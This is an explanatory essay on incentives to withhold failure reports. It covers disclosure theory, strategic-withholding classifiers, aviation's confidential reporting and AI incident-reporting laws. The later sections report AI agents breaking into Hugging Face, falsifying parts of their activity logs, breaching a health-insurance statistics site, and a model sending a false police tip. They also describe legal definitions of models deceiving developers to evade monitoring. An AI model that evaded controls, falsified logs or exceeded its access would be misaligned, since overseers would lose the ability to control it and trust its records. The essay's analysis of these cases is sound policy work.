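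The same reasoning applies to failure rates. Suppose five sites with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% compete for customers, and each can publish verified records. If none of them publishes, customers expect the average rate, 7.6%, from every site, so the three best sites gain by publishing. Customers then expect 15% from the sites that haven't published, so the site with 10% publishes too. Only the worst site is left, and customers can work out its failure rate because it hasn't published.

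Grossman assumes that sellers' statements about quality are truthful, that they cost nothing to make or check, and that buyers know the seller is informed. When quality is too hard to check, a seller can offer a warranty instead of a statement, as long as anyone can see whether the product broke down. Buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full coverage. A developer who compensated users for failures would also give them a reason to report those failures, though some users would make false claims.

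Unlike a missing label on a box, a hidden failure goes unnoticed, so the argument works only if the developer knows the total number of uses. In the running example, a developer who counted all 440 missing uses as failures would get the true rate of 5.6%, and operators would gain nothing by deleting records. But counting missing uses as failures would be unfair to operators who lost records of successes to a bad connection, and it could tempt others to invent successes.

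### When some sites have nothing to disclose

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their company's share price. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to disclose.

Suppose that out of 100 sites, 50 have a good safety record, 30 have a bad one and 20 have never kept records. If only the 50 good sites publish, 30 of the 50 silent sites, or 60%, have a bad record. If the sites without records are as likely to be unsafe as the others (30 in 80), seven or eight of them are unsafe too, and the chance that a silent site is unsafe is 75%. A site with a bad record still looks safer if it stays silent than if it publishes proof that it is unsafe, so it stays silent.

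Automatic logging would make a site's silence stronger evidence of a bad record. If the developer gave a working log to three quarters of the sites without records, and those sites published their results when they were good, about 88% of the sites that remained silent would have a bad record.

People also have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player guessed the number, and the first player earned more the higher the guess. Players revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. The players who withheld numbers expected this, and on average they were right.

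Players benefit from staying silent when others overestimate their numbers. If players with a 1 or a 2 say nothing and the others guess 2.5, both do better than they would by revealing their number, although the true average of the silent players' numbers is 1.5. The experiment used a simple game, so the size of the effect may differ among safety regulators, who have more practice. A VoxEU article about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. A regulator could do so by listing the sites that published nothing alongside those that published something, with the number of uses at each.

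### Classifiers that don't reward withholding

Software can also reward silence. Suppose a bank fills gaps in loan applications with the average value. An applicant with a poor value can then improve their chances by leaving it out. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, designed classifiers that remove this advantage. They call a classifier f truthful if

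f(x) ≥ f(x′)

whenever x′ is the same application as x with some features removed. Here f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so removing a feature can never turn a rejection into an acceptance.

One of their methods adapts logistic regression so that every feature has a value of zero or more, a missing feature counts as zero, and no coefficient is negative. A feature that counts against the applicant, such as the number of missed payments, must be reversed first. If the maximum is ten, someone with two missed payments gets 10 − 2 = 8 points, and someone who leaves the question blank gets 0, the same as someone with ten missed payments. The model therefore treats a missing answer as the worst possible answer, as Grossman's buyers do.

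Another method trains several classifiers on different sets of features and accepts an applicant if at least one classifier does. Each classifier rejects applicants who lack a feature it needs, so providing more information cannot hurt an applicant's chances.

The researchers tested their methods on credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right half the time. They first deleted 20% of the values at random to imitate unintentional gaps. The table compares the truthful version of logistic regression with the ordinary version, which had its gaps filled with typical values. Both used all the available features, with continuous ones grouped into categories.

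| Data | Ordinary, everyone reports | Ordinary, applicants withhold | Truthful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Removing the advantage of withholding lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, while ignoring that advantage lowered it by between 9 and 28. Training a separate model for each combination of available features did even worse on a four-feature version of the Australian data, where accuracy fell from 80.8% to 54.5% because applicants could in effect choose which model was applied to them. Filling in missing values was almost harmless in that version (79.6% against 79.1%), because the filled-in values happened to count against applicants.

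The applicants in these tests were simulated and knew exactly how the classifier worked. Real applicants may learn this only gradually.

Truthful classifiers can be unfair to people with nothing to disclose. In one of the paper's examples, a college wants to accept applicants who did well on one admission test, the ACT, and didn't take the other, the SAT. It can't, because applicants who did badly on the SAT would hide that score to look the same. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare the rejected applicants to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history.

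The methods also assume that the training data are truthful. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open what to do when people withheld information during data collection, as is usual with field data. A truthful classifier would give operators nothing to gain by hiding the features of a new case, but the failures they had already hidden would still be missing from the training records. In the running example, the classifier would still learn that hard uses fail 2.4% of the time instead of 20%.

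### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff can telephone a reporter for more detail before they remove names and other identifying information and add the report to a public database. They also send out safety alerts and a newsletter based on the reports, so pilots can see that someone reads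 them.

Pilots who report also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed the report within ten days, the violation was not deliberate, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

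These terms reduce p in the formula above but don't eliminate it. They also affect which errors pilots report. The waiver is most useful to a pilot who expects the FAA to find out, for example because a controller saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude. An error that nobody else noticed carries little risk of punishment, so the pilot gains less by reporting it. The database is therefore useful for learning how errors happen but not for calculating how often they happen. Removing names also makes it harder to match reports with other records, as the Dutch hospital researchers found with anonymous reports.

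Denmark provides some evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it changed its law to require aviation staff to report, while protecting them from punishment for what they reported except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, the increase doesn't show which mattered more. Many of the new reports may also have described minor events that controllers had never thought of reporting.

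### Accountability and penalties for high counts

Critics of immunity worry that it lets people escape responsibility. A company that knew about a dangerous fault could report it just before an investigation and claim protection. The American rules limit this by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, so a pilot's report doesn't take away a family's legal claim when a relative dies in a crash. A regulator can go further and protect only the report, so that it can still act on evidence from other sources.

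Heavier penalties for concealment can also keep people accountable without discouraging reports. The fine Cruise accepted was for a false report, not for the crash. Such a fine raises q but has little effect if the chance of discovery is close to zero.

Penalizing high failure counts discourages reporting. Suppose two sites each have 100 failures, and staff report 80 at one and 20 at the other. A manager who cuts bonuses at the site with more reports punishes the more honest staff, who can protect next year's bonus by reporting less. The manager could instead audit both sites and reward the share of failures that staff had reported before the audit. If the audit found ten failures at each site, staff would have reported about eight of them at the first and two at the second.

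Legal duties have had limited success. In the US hospital study described earlier, hospitals reported 33% of the events that the rules covered and 9% of the others, but the covered events were probably also more serious. The evidence for shorter forms and better feedback is weak. The Dutch hospitals with reporting built into the patient record still registered under 3% of catheter complications. The English trusts differed in many ways besides whether they told staff what had changed after reports.

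### Legitimate reasons to withhold

Some people withhold failures to protect somebody's privacy. A patient may not want a company to read about their illness, and a hospital may have no right to share the record. A rule that assumes people who withhold failures have done something wrong would penalise them for being careful.

A developer can ask for less information in each report. For example, chatbot companies that store a whole conversation when a user rates one answer could offer a second button that sends only the date, the type of task and the fact that the answer was wrong. The developer would learn less about the cause of each failure but would get a better count of failures.

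Another option is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In a simple later version, an operator tosses a coin in private after each use. On heads they write "failed" whatever happened, and on tails they write the truth. Nobody can tell from a single entry whether the use failed. If the true failure rate is p, the share of entries marked "failed" is

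0.5 + 0.5 × p.

In the running example, operators would write "failed" for about 60% of the 2,000 hard uses, so p = (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 20%. The coin adds random error, so the 95% range would be about 16% to 24%, compared with 18% to 22% for honest reports without a coin. The method gives the developer no reliable label for any single case, and it fails if operators ignore the coin and write "worked".

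Companies can have good reasons for secrecy too, since a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. California's AI safety law allows developers to black out trade secrets and security details in the safety documents they have to publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, which they could not do if the developer had left it out without saying so.

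### What AI companies must report

Several laws and official practices now cover AI incidents, but most apply only to severe harm.

| Rules | What they cover | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | "Critical safety incidents" involving the largest models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
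| European Union | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to a listed company's investors | Four business days after the company decides that they do |
| US federal practices for AI agents | Incidents and near misses in which an agent breaks through its controls | None, as they are voluntary |

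No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Other laws may apply if an incident exposes personal data or a company misleads consumers about safety.

The federal government has since asked for more. In October, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A few days later it put a defence official in charge of designing a process for this, and the next day three federal agencies published the voluntary practices in the table. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test.

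### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much depends on the definition of an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report in four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
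- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The break-in injured nobody and did no serious damage to property, so only the last situation could apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The developer is the first to judge whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. California officials judged that the incident did not meet the threshold. But at a hearing in August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. A lack of reports can't settle that, since there may have been no critical incidents, or companies may not have reported them.

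The EU's AI Office found OpenAI's notification of the break-in insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident focuses on harm, such as death or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

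The voluntary US practices would probably cover the break-in. As Hoefer explains, they include any case in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if this affects nobody outside the company. They exclude cases caused mainly by an outsider who manipulated the agent.

A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help if the company discovers the incident late. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a 15-day deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached a statistics site of Australia's health insurance system, then wrote to a general public inbox. A deadline could have shortened that delay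 if the incident had been serious enough to fall under the rules.

### Proposals for better AI reporting

GovAI, a research organisation, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator could learn sooner which safeguards tend to fail. But companies have more freedom to decide what counts as a near miss, so their reporting rates may differ even more than they do for actual harm. A company that reports many near misses may just be monitoring its models more closely.

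GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Both would raise the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures and share what they learned, and independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases.

Without such a requirement, the company sets the terms of any outside investigation. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in but limited them to an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity earlier, in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

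To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting. Hoefer, who cites the GovAI brief, explains that companies might want this protection because a good incident report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what a prosecutor or someone suing the company would look for. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier suggested combining safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The aviation rules offer a model, but a company has more to gain from immunity than a single pilot does, and it is harder to tell whether a company's failure was deliberate.

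A California law already offers a different protection by exempting incident reports from public records requests. Companies can be more open with the state as a result, but other developers and researchers can't read the reports. The law also helps certain employees report what their managers would rather keep quiet. It bans retaliation against them for disclosing catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

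In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang point out that when people run a model on their own computers, its developer often can't observe what goes wrong. They want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model, and they argue that New York's law gives some of them reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest.

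Even with all these changes, incident laws would supply few of the records a developer needs to estimate how often ordinary failures occur. A chatbot's wrong answer about tax is neither a catastrophe nor a near miss, so the developer would still depend on users to report it.
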